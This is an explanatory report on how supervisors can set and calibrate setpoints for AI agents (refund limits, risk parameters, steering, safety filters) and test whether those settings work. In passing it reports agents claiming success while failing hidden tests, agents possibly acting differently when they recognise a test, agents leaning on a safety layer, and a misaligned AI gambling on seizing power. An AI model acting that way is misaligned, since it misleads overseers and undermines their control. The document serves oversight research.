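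Code can compare a payment with $500, but it can't measure whether a refusal was unfair. It may also measure the wrong thing. If the $500 limit applies to each payment, an agent can pay a $600 refund in three parts of $200, so the shop should limit the total per order. A threshold can also make an agent pay a claim with a suspicion score of 0.69 and hold one with 0.71, even if the score isn't accurate enough to distinguish them. Several constraints together may leave no permitted action, so the designer needs a fallback, such as passing the case to a person.

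### Weights and limits in a space program

Engineers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory tried both weights and limits in a three-year program on autonomous satellites. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a neural network steers one or more spacecraft around another to inspect it, while a person supervises. The engineers developed the system for a hypothetical mission and tested it in simulation and with drones standing in for satellites.

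The team hoped to let operators change the weights on mission goals in real time, for example to accept a slower inspection to save fuel. In one of the program's studies, agents trained across a range of weights followed operators' preferences and used much less fuel than the baseline agents, while still inspecting well. But the method wasn't mature enough for the operators' interface. Instead, operators choose among agents trained in advance with different priorities, such as one that conserves fuel and one that is more aggressive, and have few ways to direct the agent after that. Simpler planners do let operators change weights directly, so the obstacle was this learning method rather than the idea of adjustable weights.

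Operators have much more control over a separate safety layer, which the engineers call run time assurance. It checks each command from the network before the thrusters act on it. If u_des is the command the network wants and u is a possible replacement, the main version of the filter picks the u that

minimizes ‖u_des − u‖², subject to every safety constraint.

The filter leaves safe commands unchanged and makes the smallest correction needed to make an unsafe command safe. For constraints it can't enforce this way, such as a cap on total fuel, it can switch to a verified backup controller. Operators can set each constraint's value, rank the constraints and turn them on or off. Because the filter works with any controller, operators can set a new minimum distance without retraining the network.

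This arrangement also shows that a limit can be binding on the agent but adjustable by the supervisor. The network can't go below the minimum distance to save fuel, but the operator can lower that minimum or switch it off. A designer has to decide separately who may change each limit.

Agents trained with the safety layer came to depend on it to take over in risky situations, unless the training also penalized them for each intervention. So if the shop trains its refund agents with the payment block in place, it should count each blocked payment as an error.

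Hobbs and colleagues left studies with operators to future work, so the program shows what engineers could build but not how well people supervise with it. The safety layer also used equations for how spacecraft move to predict whether a command would lead to a collision, and no one has such equations for predicting whether a refusal will lose a customer.

### A risk parameter

Economists describe an attitude to risk with a utility function, which converts an amount of money x into a value u(x). A person or agent with that attitude picks the option with the highest average utility. One common form, constant absolute risk aversion or CARA, is

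u(x) = −e^(−αx).

The supervisor sets α. A higher α means stronger risk aversion, and as α approaches zero the agent simply maximizes the average amount of money. To see what a value of α means, we can calculate the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount the agent considers just as good as a gamble X:

CE(X) = −(1/α) ln E[e^(−αX)],

where E is the average over the possible outcomes. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, work through a coin flip for $100 or nothing with α = 0.01 per dollar. The average of e^(−0.01X) is 0.5 × e^(−1) + 0.5 = 0.684, so the certainty equivalent is −100 × ln 0.684, or about $38. The agent would take the coin flip over a sure $37 but not over a sure $39. With α = 0.001 the certainty equivalent is about $49, and with α = 0.05 it is about $14.

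A value of α that seems sensible for a coin flip can be bad for a business. Suppose a certain kind of claim is honest 80% of the time. Paying an honest claim earns the shop $60 because the customer comes back, while paying a false one loses $170. Holding the claim earns nothing. Paying is worth 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 170 = $14 on average. An agent with α = 0.001 values paying at about $10, so it pays. An agent with α = 0.01 values paying at about −$43, so it holds the claim. Over a thousand such claims, the second agent gives up an expected $14,000. If the claims are independent, the chance that paying them all would lose money is less than one in 100,000. A shop with many small claims should therefore keep α close to zero, unless one group of fraudsters might be behind many of them.

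The parameter also has a unit, which is easy to overlook. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, divide payoffs by 250 before applying the CARA formula, so their α of 2 corresponds to 0.008 per dollar, slightly below Dhoot and colleagues' 0.01. Another common form, constant relative risk aversion, makes the agent's caution depend on its wealth:

u(x) = (x^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), or ln x when γ = 1.

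A supervisor who sets γ also has to say what counts as a refund agent's wealth.

Code can calculate these formulas exactly when the probabilities are known. Making a language model choose as if it had a particular α is harder. Wang and colleagues tried this with six small open models. They generated lotteries, used a target utility function to identify the preferred option in each, and measured how often the models chose it.

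Telling a model to be cautious or aggressive changed its answers in the intended direction. On a standard 13-question risk survey, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 15.9 when told to be cautious, 22.7 with a neutral prompt and 44.6 when told to be aggressive, where 33 or more counts as high risk tolerance. But a word like "cautious" can't be used to request a specific value. Showing the models up to 40 examples of the right choices didn't improve their agreement with the target.

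Further training worked better, and the most successful method trained the model to prefer the right choice over the wrong one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then agreed with the target on 91% to 98% of new lotteries, depending on the utility function. However, the training changed the models' attitude to financial risk more than their attitude to health, ethical and social risks. Each setting also required its own trained version, so a supervisor would have to pick from a menu, as the satellite operators do.

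Dhoot and colleagues tried to teach newer models a risk attitude that carries over to unfamiliar decisions. They wanted a misaligned AI to prefer a modest, certain payment for cooperating over a gamble on seizing more. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character, including the formula with α = 0.01, and trained four models to act as though the description were always in their instructions.

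The results depended on the model. When the researchers changed the format of the decisions, the best versions of two Qwen models made the right choice in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the original format. On two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every gamble close to its intended point of indifference. In the Gemma models, the attitude also carried over only weakly to decisions about another person's money, the kind a refund agent makes. All four models also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which was unintended.

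### Written instructions

The easiest way to express a setpoint is to write it down, as in "ask before you pay more than $200". The supervisor writes the rule, the software adds it to the text the model reads, and the model interprets it alongside the rest of that text. This method needs no formula or training and can express wishes that no code can check, such as "be generous to flood victims", but it doesn't force the agent to comply.

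*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 60 coding tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules. The models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the applicable rules. Compliance with numeric bounds was about average, at 79.4%. Every model did 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points worse on rules that opposed what it would have done unprompted. A supervisor most needs those rules to work, since an agent that already asks before large payments doesn't need the instruction. The exact percentages are uncertain because another model graded most of the results, and in an earlier check its verdicts matched people's only 69% of the time. Stronger models have come out since.

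An agent working in business software may drop a rule before it starts reasoning about the problem. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) lists ignored constraints of this kind among an agent's main failures on complex tasks.

Instructions can also have too much effect, or the wrong one. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) told models to adopt different risk attitudes in an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you, however you feel about risk. Models told to be risk-averse bid 4.71 too little on average, compared with 2.67 without the instruction. A risk-seeking instruction made Claude bid 8.40 too much.

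Rules can conflict in ways their author doesn't notice. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents a 278-word file of rules. One rule asked for idempotency keys, which stop a repeated request from taking effect twice. Another asked the agent to do exactly what the task required, and these tasks didn't require the keys. Three agents left the keys out, but Codex CLI added them, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported success while failing more than half of the hidden tests. The tests reflected Dhuri's own reading of the rules, and the failures came from only four small projects. Still, a supervisor who adds "be generous" to a file that already says "follow the policy exactly" can't be sure how twenty agents will combine the two.

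### Written rules compared with enforced ones

Developers often back up written rules with hooks, small programs that run automatically at fixed points in an agent's work. A hook that runs before each action can block that action. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) advises developers to use a hook whenever they need a guarantee, because written guidance is only advisory. But if a hook consults a language model, its result may vary even though the hook always runs.

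*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) found developers making the same comparison in 102 Reddit discussions about coding agents. One developer said written guidance could be "quietly deprioritised once context fills up", whereas "a hook is code; it fires every time". Another treated having to repeat an instruction as a sign of "a missing hook". These comments come from people who chose to post and are not measurements, but two small tests support them.

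*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) compared two similar systems in which one agent writes code and another reviews it. The first enforced its limits in software. The second stated them only in prompts, and one of its writing phases ran for 67 iterations despite a limit of 30. The systems also differed in other ways, such as how they handled memory, so enforcement may not explain the whole difference.

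Dhuri also placed a gate, a filter with no AI model in it, between three of the agents and a mock online service. Agents tried to make forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps, three times without the rules file and twice with it, and the gate blocked all of them. In 45 runs with a neutral file and no gate, forbidden requests reached the service seven times. There were too few attempts to show whether the rules file discouraged them, and because of a scripting error, Dhuri never tested the rules file with the service but without the gate.

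For the refund ceiling, it makes sense to use both an instruction and a limit in code. The instruction is to ask before paying more than $200, which keeps agents from proposing payments that will fail. The code blocks payments above that amount when agents don't ask.

### Changes to the model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers, its activations. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait, and then push the model along it:

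h ← h + kv.

Here h is the model's activations at some layer, v is the direction and k is the strength of the push. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) found one such direction by comparing a model's activations on risk-related and safety-related words, and others from the model's own choices about risk. The supervisor sets k, but it has no natural meaning, so someone has to calibrate it. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* did this by finding the k that made agents switch to a gamble at a chosen reward. Steering changed the agents' behavior more smoothly than prompts did.

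The "agency sliders" proposed by Boddy and Joseph would automate the choice of k. The design adapts an earlier dashboard for adjusting a chatbot's internal picture of its user, including the user's age and education. It would work as follows:

1. The supervisor sets a target between −1 and 1 for each of the three traits: preference rigidity, independent operation (how far the agent proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking) and goal persistence.
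2. Developers train two probes for each trait. One reads the activations and gives the trait a score, and the other supplies the direction v. Developers apply the push at the layers where it has the largest effect in tests.
3. While the agent works, a controller compares the first probe's score with the target and adjusts k until they match.

For example, suppose the reading for independent operation is 0.6 and the supervisor wants 0.2. If each unit of k raises the reading by 0.5, the controller settles at k = −0.8.

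This proposal has not been tested in experiments, and there are reasons to doubt that it would work as smoothly as a thermostat. If the probe's score is a weighted sum of the activations, w·h, then adding kv changes the score by k(w·v) whether or not the agent behaves any differently. The controller could therefore bring the score to its target while the agent asks for help no more often than before. The traits may also overlap. If the direction for persistence points partly the same way as the one for independence, steering one trait also changes the other's score. The controllers might then work against each other, and larger changes to the activations risk the losses in accuracy that *RealControlBench* found with other steering methods.

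Steering also requires access to the model's activations. An organization that runs an open model on its own computers has this access, but one that pays for a hosted model usually doesn't.

### Connecting the refund team's setpoints

The shop can use a different mechanism for each setpoint. Code should enforce the refund ceiling by sending larger payments to a person, while the payment system separately rejects anything above $500. For the suspicion threshold, a fraud model can score each claim and code can compare the score with 0.7, so the agents don't have to judge what 0.7 means.

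For the referral share, each agent can rate its confidence in a decision and refer the case when the rating is below a cutoff. Software then raises or lowers the cutoff until the share is near 10%. This also avoids the all-or-nothing problem if the confidence ratings vary enough between claims.

Generosity toward flood victims is best handled by a written instruction, at least until the shop can define who qualifies. If the shop obtains a list of affected postcodes, code can apply a higher ceiling to customers there.

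## Testing whether a setpoint does what its label says

A supervisor who lowers the suspicion threshold wants the agents to catch more false claims, but the change might do nothing or mostly delay honest customers. To find out, someone has to run the agents at several settings and measure what they do, which engineers call calibration.

### A calibration procedure

The tester first chooses a measure that doesn't depend on the agents' own account, such as the share of known false claims that the agents hold. The tester then runs the agents on the same cases at five or more settings. If the cases differed between settings, the tester couldn't tell whether the setting or the cases had caused a change. Language models can also answer the same case differently each time, so each case needs several runs.

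The tester then plots the setting against the measured behavior and checks seven things:

1. Direction: whether behavior moves the intended way as the setting changes.
2. Range: whether the settings cover all the behavior a supervisor might want.
3. Evenness: whether equal steps in the setting produce similar steps in behavior.
4. Side effects: what else changes.
5. Stability: whether behavior stays the same when someone rewords the instruction or the case.
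6. Transfer: whether the setting works on kinds of cases that weren't in the test.
7. Persistence: whether it still works after hours of work.

Suppose the shop tests the suspicion threshold on 1,000 old claims whose outcomes it knows. Of these, 80 were false and 920 were honest, and 120 of the honest ones came from first-time customers. The results below are invented.

| Threshold | False claims held (of 80) | Honest claims held (of 920) | Honest first-time customers held (of 120) |
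|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 58 | 122 | 106 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 128 | 107 |

The setpoint changes behavior in the right direction, but in uneven steps. Moving it from 0.9 to 0.8 has no effect, because the fraud model gave no claim a score in that range. A supervisor who sees no effect may then move the setpoint much further than necessary.

Held claims jump from 50 to 180 when the setpoint drops from 0.7 to 0.6. On a normal day of two thousand claims, that would mean 360 holds instead of 100. The fraud model has little information about first-time customers and gives most of them a score of 0.65. Testing 0.66 and 0.64 would locate the jump more precisely, but no setting can smooth it. These claims all have the same score, so the shop has to improve the score itself.

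At 0.6 the agents catch 58 false claims instead of 40, but they also hold 112 more honest customers, 104 of them on their first order. A supervisor who looked only at fraud would consider 0.6 a success. The range of settings may also be too narrow. Even at 0.5 the agents miss 16 false claims, so none of these settings would let a supervisor catch nine in ten.

To test stability, the tester can reword each claim as a polite, angry or misspelled message, keeping the facts the same, and count how many claims cross the threshold. To test transfer, the shop can use claims from the holiday season or a new product line. To test persistence, it can insert the same fifty claims at the start and end of an agent's working session. A written instruction to be suspicious might have less effect as the day goes on, though code that compares a score with 0.7 will keep working the same way.

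It also helps to include claims that suspicion shouldn't affect, such as those where the warehouse has already received the item undamaged. If the agents hold more of these claims at a lower threshold, the setting is changing something besides their response to likely fraud.

### Interpreting tracking error

If the agents refer 13% of cases when the setpoint is 10%, the tracking error is −3 percentage points. Whether that matters depends on the number of cases. If an agent refers each case independently with probability p, the share it refers out of n cases has a standard deviation of

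√(p(1 − p)/n).

If the true rate is 10%, the standard deviation of the daily share is about 0.7 percentage points for the whole team's 2,000 claims, so the share will usually fall between 8.7% and 11.3%. A result of 13% therefore needs an explanation. For one agent with 100 claims, the standard deviation is 3 points, so anything from 4% to 16% would be unremarkable. Related claims, such as those from a product recall, make the share vary more.

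An agent can follow the suspicion threshold exactly even when the number doesn't mean what the supervisor thinks it does. Of the claims scored between 0.6 and 0.7, 60% to 70% should be false. In the test, 130 claims fell in that range and only 18 (14%) were false. The agents made no errors in applying the threshold, so retraining them wouldn't help.

When a change affects several qualities, one total error isn't enough. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, separate moving too far or not far enough from moving sideways. They put each quality on a scale from 0 to 1 and treat behavior as a point: z₀ before the request, z* as requested and ẑ as observed. With d = z* − z₀ as the requested change,

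miscalibration = |(z* − ẑ) · d| / ‖d‖².

The sideways part, called orthogonality, is the length of the movement at right angles to d divided by the length of the whole movement from z₀ to ẑ. It is 0 if none of the movement was a side effect and 1 if all of it was.

Suppose the refund supervisor wants to catch 60 of the 80 false claims instead of 40 without holding more honest customers. The requested change in the shares of false and honest claims held is (0.25, 0). Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 produces (0.225, 0.122). Miscalibration is 0.025/0.25 = 0.10, which is small, but orthogonality is 0.122/0.256 = 0.48. These figures depend on the choice of scales, which here count one percentage point of honest claims the same as one point of false claims, although a point of honest claims affects more than eleven times as many people.

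### Side effects of steering one trait

Chang and colleagues used these measures to test how well language models rewrite text on request. They set 32 goals for each of 64 texts, involving reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.455 for a 70-billion-parameter one. But the lowest median orthogonality for any model was still 0.718. When asked for harder text with no mention of formality, a Llama model also made the text more formal. It did worse when asked to raise difficulty and lower formality than when asked to raise both.

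Changing the prompt, even to tell the model to change nothing else, left the side effects severe. Training one small model to reduce its total error worked better, cutting that error from 0.300 to 0.119 on a simpler version of the task. Its orthogonality didn't improve, going from 0.147 to 0.160, partly because the untrained model had returned the original text unchanged in 13.2% of cases, which avoids all side effects. When the researchers rewarded the model only for avoiding side effects, its miscalibration rose from 0.986 to 1.463. A low rate of side effects is therefore useful only if the setting also does what its label says.

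Steering a model's internal activity has similar problems. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three small open models toward 67 behaviors, such as conciseness and admitting uncertainty, one at a time and at five strengths. Another language model then scored every response for all 67 behaviors, which makes the study a good example of how to test for side effects.

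For 15 to 20 of the behaviors, depending on the model, steering did not reliably change even the intended behavior. When it worked, it also changed an average of 22 to 33 other behaviors. The typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for steering in a random direction. Much of the change followed one pattern, in which responses became more elaborate or more terse.

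The side effects weren't always symmetrical. Steering one model toward thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. So a tester who has checked that steering toward caution doesn't affect speed still needs to check whether steering toward speed affects caution.

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered an agent on five traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, attitude to risk and deference. The agent could run code, search the web, handle files and ask the user questions. It worked through 50 scenarios under each of 36 conditions, for a total of 1,800 runs.

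All five settings mainly changed whether the agent acted or asked. At strength 2, the autonomy setting cut questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. Part of the overlap between settings comes from the measures, since Yap counted a run as autonomous if the agent asked nothing and deferential if it asked anything. Still, a supervisor given these five settings would have much less independent control than their names suggest.

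Yap's results also show why a test needs to include strengths in the middle of the range. At strength 3, the tool-use setting raised tool calls per scenario from 1.34 to 4.26. At strength 2, however, the agent used no tools in 58% of scenarios, compared with 38% without steering. A tester who tried only strengths 0 and 3 would have expected strength 2 to fall in between.

Yap's probe could detect the risk trait about as well as it detected eagerness to use tools, but the risk setting failed altogether because pushing the model in that trait's direction only made it less active. The same could happen with Boddy and Joseph's agency sliders.

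Steering some traits also reduces a model's accuracy more than steering others. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) found that making a small Llama model more concise or diplomatic kept its accuracy on test questions within 5 to 10 points of normal, while making it emotional or creative reduced accuracy severely. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), activation steering increased hallucination over 60 points more than prompting did, but was 40 to 60 points worse than prompting at making a model act like a doctor or like Marie Curie. Success in steering one trait is therefore weak evidence that steering another will work.

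### How steady models' own risk attitudes are

A model has some attitude to risk before anyone sets a level. If that attitude varies with the wording or the task, the same adjustment won't produce consistent behavior.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues tested this in November in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (2026). In their stability test, a model chose between a coin flip for 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. They gave it each choice 50 times and estimated its certainty equivalent. They then tried 37 rewordings with the same information and 31 versions with an irrelevant sentence added.

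Of the four leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 barely changed. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent varied by up to 0.86 tokens even after the researchers set aside the most extreme fifth of the rewordings, and by 1.46 tokens depending on whether the model saw the eleven amounts together or separately. The paper describes Opus 5 as the more stable model, but its figures measure variation and show that Opus 5 was less stable.

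The steady models may not have a risk attitude in the ordinary sense. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models increasingly calculate the average payoff and choose the larger number, which gives the same answer however someone phrases the question. The models were less steady when the stakes grew. As a gamble's average value rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from neutral to giving up about 8% of that value for certainty, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from giving up 10% to 24%. A setpoint that works for $20 refunds therefore needs a separate test at $200.

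Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose between a gamble and a sure option. On a question about how much autonomy an AI should have, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. It gave no explanation for these refusals, so they may come from a safety filter reacting to the wording rather than from caution about the gamble. Opus 5 refused none of its 17,750 calls. A tester should count refusals as a separate outcome, because dropping them leaves an unrepresentative set of answers.

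*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, July 2026) reached a more encouraging conclusion. The researchers gave six models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone through unpredictable wind, judging how urgently a patient needed care, and investing money. Each participant rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared this rating with how cautiously the participant then acted. This method distinguishes an agent that misjudges a risk from one that sees the risk and accepts it. Refund agents could likewise record their estimate of the likelihood of fraud before deciding whether to pay.

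Five of the six models kept the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the least cautious in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. How strongly a model responded to rising danger varied by task, even among the other five. This is modest evidence because there were only six models and the order was perfect only after excluding Grok 4. A supervisor also needs more than a stable order, since all five models could become more cautious on a new task and still keep their order.

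The two studies seem to disagree about how much models differ. Sun and colleagues found distinct and fairly stable attitudes, while Mikaelson and colleagues found that most recent models were close to neutral and that Opus 5 varied with the situation. Part of the disagreement comes from the tasks. The value of a coin flip with stated payoffs can be calculated, whereas a drone pilot has to estimate the danger from incomplete information. Mikaelson and colleagues found that older models came closer to neutral when the format made the calculation easier.

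They also found that models answered more consistently when a story stated a definite consequence, such as a bridge closing below some level, than when they had to decide for themselves how bad a low outcome was. On a common scale, rewording changed answers by 0.01 to 0.06 in the first kind of story and by 0.15 to 0.24 in the second. The instruction "Be careful with suspicious claims" resembles the second kind. But the difference in tasks may not be the whole explanation, because Sun and colleagues tested earlier models and no one has run both sets of tasks on the same models.

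### What happens when someone assigns a risk attitude

Unlike those two studies, *Engineering Simplicity* tested whether a model adopts an attitude on request. It used tasks where the best strategy is the same for everyone, so an assigned attitude should have made no difference. Besides the auctions in which risk-averse agents bid too little, it had agents play students ranking four schools, under matching rules that make an honest ranking the best one. Without a risk instruction, agents put 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order. When told to be risk-averse, they misordered about 18.8%.

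Even an instruction to be risk-neutral had mixed effects, reducing the average underbid from 2.67 to 1.82 but making the school rankings worse. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were old by late 2026, and newer ones may make fewer of these errors. The experiment still shows why it helps to test cases that a setting shouldn't affect.

Assigned risk attitudes had large effects in a task where attitude should matter, but they formed a poor scale. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) wrote eight short descriptions of risk attitudes and gave each to 50 agents, 400 in total, all running on Llama-3.3-70B. In each of 120 rounds, an agent chose one of nine places to look for food. Places further along yielded more but carried a higher risk of attack, which the agent had to learn from experience.

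The researchers estimated a number, θ, from these choices. A value of 1 means the agent seeks the highest average payoff, and lower values mean more caution. People playing the same game averaged 0.74.

| Description given to the agent (paraphrased) | Estimated θ |
|---|---|
| Avoiding risk is wise; take the safe option | 0.00 |
| Risk-taking is generally unwise; lean toward the safer option | 0.00 |
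| The highest average payoff is best; weigh gains and losses evenly | 0.33 |
| Take the bolder option only when it pays on balance | 0.57 |
| Weigh risk and safety about equally | 0.70 |
| Risk-taking is generally worthwhile; lean toward the bolder option | 1.40 |
| Moderate risks are generally worthwhile; lean toward the bolder option | 1.43 |
| Taking risks for a large reward is worthwhile; go for the bold option | 1.46 |

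The descriptions generally shift θ in the intended direction. Across the five that the researchers wrote to range from cautious to bold, the correlation between rank and θ was 0.94. But the two most cautious descriptions had identical effects, with every agent staying at the safest place for all 120 rounds. The three boldest had almost the same effect as each other, and no description produced a θ between 0.70 and 1.40. A supervisor choosing among the eight descriptions would therefore see little or no difference between settings at either end and a jump near the middle.

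Agents given the third description are supposed to seek the highest average payoff, which should give a θ of 1. Their measured θ was 0.33, making them more cautious than agents with no description, who averaged 0.65. Okada and colleagues used this description as their "averse" profile because of how the agents behaved, even though its wording is neutral. Naming a setting after its measured effect is sensible, but a supervisor who read only the description would expect neutral behavior.

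The auction and foraging results are compatible, since attitude should affect foraging but not bidding. In both, however, the wording predicted the size of the effect poorly. In a smaller pilot, descriptions based on broad personality traits moved θ only between 0.07 and 0.92, compared with 0 to about 1.35 for descriptions of risk-taking itself.

The 120 rounds don't show that an attitude persists through a long session, because the researchers sent the description again with every request, along with a table of earlier rounds. Maintaining the attitude is harder for an agent that reads its instructions only once, in the morning. Repeating the setpoint with each claim is one simple precaution.

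Working with other agents can also change an agent's behavior. Okada and colleagues later paired agents with different attitudes, and each pair went to the midpoint of its two choices. The cautious partners moved about 0.7 places toward the bold ones, and the bold partners moved about 0.4 places toward the cautious ones. If refund agents discuss cases with each other, the shop should therefore test them together as well as alone.

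### Why the agent's own account is a poor measure

An instruction can change how an agent talks without changing what it does, so asking an agent how cautious it is can mislead, though it is much easier than testing its behavior. In *Engineering Simplicity*, agents wrote a short plan before each bid. Asking them to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that mentioned it from 2% to 43%, with no clear improvement in their bids. Telling them that a bid determines whether they win, not what they pay, reduced the average error from 3.20 to 1.95, yet none of their 600 plans repeated the point.

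A plan can still help predict an individual action. When an agent named an amount in its plan, it almost always bid that amount. But the plans did not reliably show whether an instruction had improved the bidding, which is what calibration has to establish.

Opinions an agent gives outside the task may be even less informative. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that a model often called an action harmful when asked about it separately, yet took that action during a test.

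The refund team's referral share also relies on self-report, in this case the agents' confidence ratings. Software can bring the share to exactly 10% even if the ratings are meaningless. To check them, staff could judge 100 decisions from cases that the agents referred and 100 from cases that they kept. If 20 of the referred decisions were wrong and only 5 of the others, the ratings would be helping to identify the cases that agents are more likely to get wrong. If the numbers were 8 and 7, using the ratings would be little better than referring cases at random.

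Behavioral tests can mislead, because an agent that recognizes a test may follow the setpoint only during the test. Repeated order numbers or implausibly tidy complaints could reveal a test. The shop can make test claims look like real ones and mix them into the normal queue, but it should also compare the test results with how the agent handles real claims.

Suppose an agent that follows a written instruction to be suspicious holds 5% of claims in the test and 3% in live work. The live claims may be more honest. The tester can check this by running the live claims through the test system. If the agent holds 5% of them there, the claims don't explain the gap, and the tester should look for whatever differs between the two systems, including signs that the agent can tell them apart.

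## Designing the controls the supervisor uses

The controls determine what a supervisor can ask of the agents and how much work it takes to ask. The refund supervisor sets three numbers, but a designer could instead offer on/off switches for goals, linked sliders, or a menu of named strategies. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) reports the most direct experiment on this choice, in which people could change the priorities of an automatic planner while it directed four unmanned vehicles.

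### Three ways to set a planner's priorities

In the simulation, two aircraft and a boat searched for moving targets and followed them, and an armed aircraft could destroy the hostile ones. The planner assigned tasks and proposed schedules, which the operator could accept, reject or modify. People still had to identify each target and approve every missile launch, so the experiment combined adjustable priorities with action approval.

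The adjustable planner could give weight to five goals: covering new ground, carrying out searches the operator had requested, tracking known targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. Thirty people took part, mostly students, with an average age of 21. Ten used each of three interfaces:

- with fixed priorities, the planner kept the weights its designers had chosen;
- with single choice, the operator could turn on one of the five goals at a time;
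- with free combination, the operator could turn on any of them together, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible settings instead of five.

Each person ran two 20-minute missions. In the steady mission, the rules of engagement, which are orders about what to do and what is forbidden, stayed the same: track every target found and destroy the hostile ones. In the changing mission, new orders arrived every five minutes:

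| Minute | Orders |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cover as much area as possible; tracking is a low priority; destroy nothing |
| 5 | Search the southeast and southwest; second, track known targets; destroy nothing |
| 10 | Track all targets closely; second, save fuel; third, destroy hostile targets |
| 15 | Destroy all hostile targets |

The averages below come from Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, a thesis on the same experiment.

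| Measure | Fixed priorities | Single choice | Free combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found out of 10, steady mission | 7.2 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| Targets found out of 10, changing mission | 9.0 | 9.1 | 8.9 |
| Targets found in the first 5 minutes, changing mission | 5.8 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Correct answers to questions about the changing mission | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Confidence from 1 to 5, changing mission | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
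| Changes to priorities per mission | none possible | 28.3 | 12.4 |
| People who destroyed a target while it was forbidden | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Overall performance did not differ significantly between the interfaces, whether measured by area covered, targets found, time spent tracking or hostile targets destroyed. People with free combination had better situation awareness (they knew more about what was happening in the mission). They also rated their confidence and performance highest. The extra controls didn't make people measurably busier.

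Single-choice users changed the priorities about every 42 seconds, while users who could combine them freely did so every 97 seconds. When a single-choice user selected covering new ground, the planner stopped tracking known targets and ignored requested searches, so anyone who wanted two of these had to keep switching. Four of the ten complained in writing about the restriction. But it probably helped single-choice users in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when the orders put one goal above everything else.

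The three people who broke the rules of engagement all used single choice. The planner proposed strikes only when the destruction goal was on, so they had probably turned it on, perhaps while trying out options. The approval step did not prevent the strikes because they then approved the launch. Clare and colleagues think the constant switching created more chances for error, though they could not rule out inexperience or poor training.

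### How much thirty people can show

The results don't establish that the interfaces perform equally well. With ten people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. In the steady mission, people with fixed priorities found 7.2 targets, compared with 8.7 for single choice, but the significance test combined these results with those from the changing mission, where every group found about nine.

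The rule-breaking suggests, but does not establish, that the interface mattered. If it made no difference, the chance that all three offenders would be in the single-choice group is 10/30 × 9/29 × 8/28, or about 3%. The chance that all three would be in the same group, whichever it was, is about 9%. The absence of offenders in the other groups does not show that their interfaces are safe. Even if a quarter of all users would break the rules with free combination, a group of ten would contain no offenders about 6% of the time.

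Clare counted about 36 statistical tests. At the usual 5% level, that many tests produce roughly two false positives even if there are no real effects. The thesis lists only two differences between interfaces that remain significant under a stricter threshold that allows for this: free-combination users rated their performance and confidence higher than fixed-priority users did, and single-choice users made more changes. The advantage in situation awareness is not significant at that threshold. Each person got two questions in the changing mission, so 95% and 70% amount to 19 and 14 correct answers out of 20.

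A design fault also put the fixed-priority group at a disadvantage. In the first ten minutes of the changing mission, these users couldn't stop the planner from proposing forbidden strikes. All ten had to cancel at least one, and canceling relabeled the hostile target as unknown. They took 22 seconds to answer a message that arrived about four minutes in, compared with 9 for the other groups. Fixed priorities may leave people with less spare attention, but these users may just have been dealing with unwanted strikes. In the steady mission, where strikes were allowed, response times did not differ significantly.

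The experiment gives good evidence that operators make more adjustments when they can set only one goal at a time, and that they feel more confident when they can combine goals. It gives weaker evidence about safety and awareness, and none about supervision that lasts for weeks. A refund supervisor also has time to think, whereas these operators had new orders every five minutes.

### Switches, numbers and the meaning of "off"

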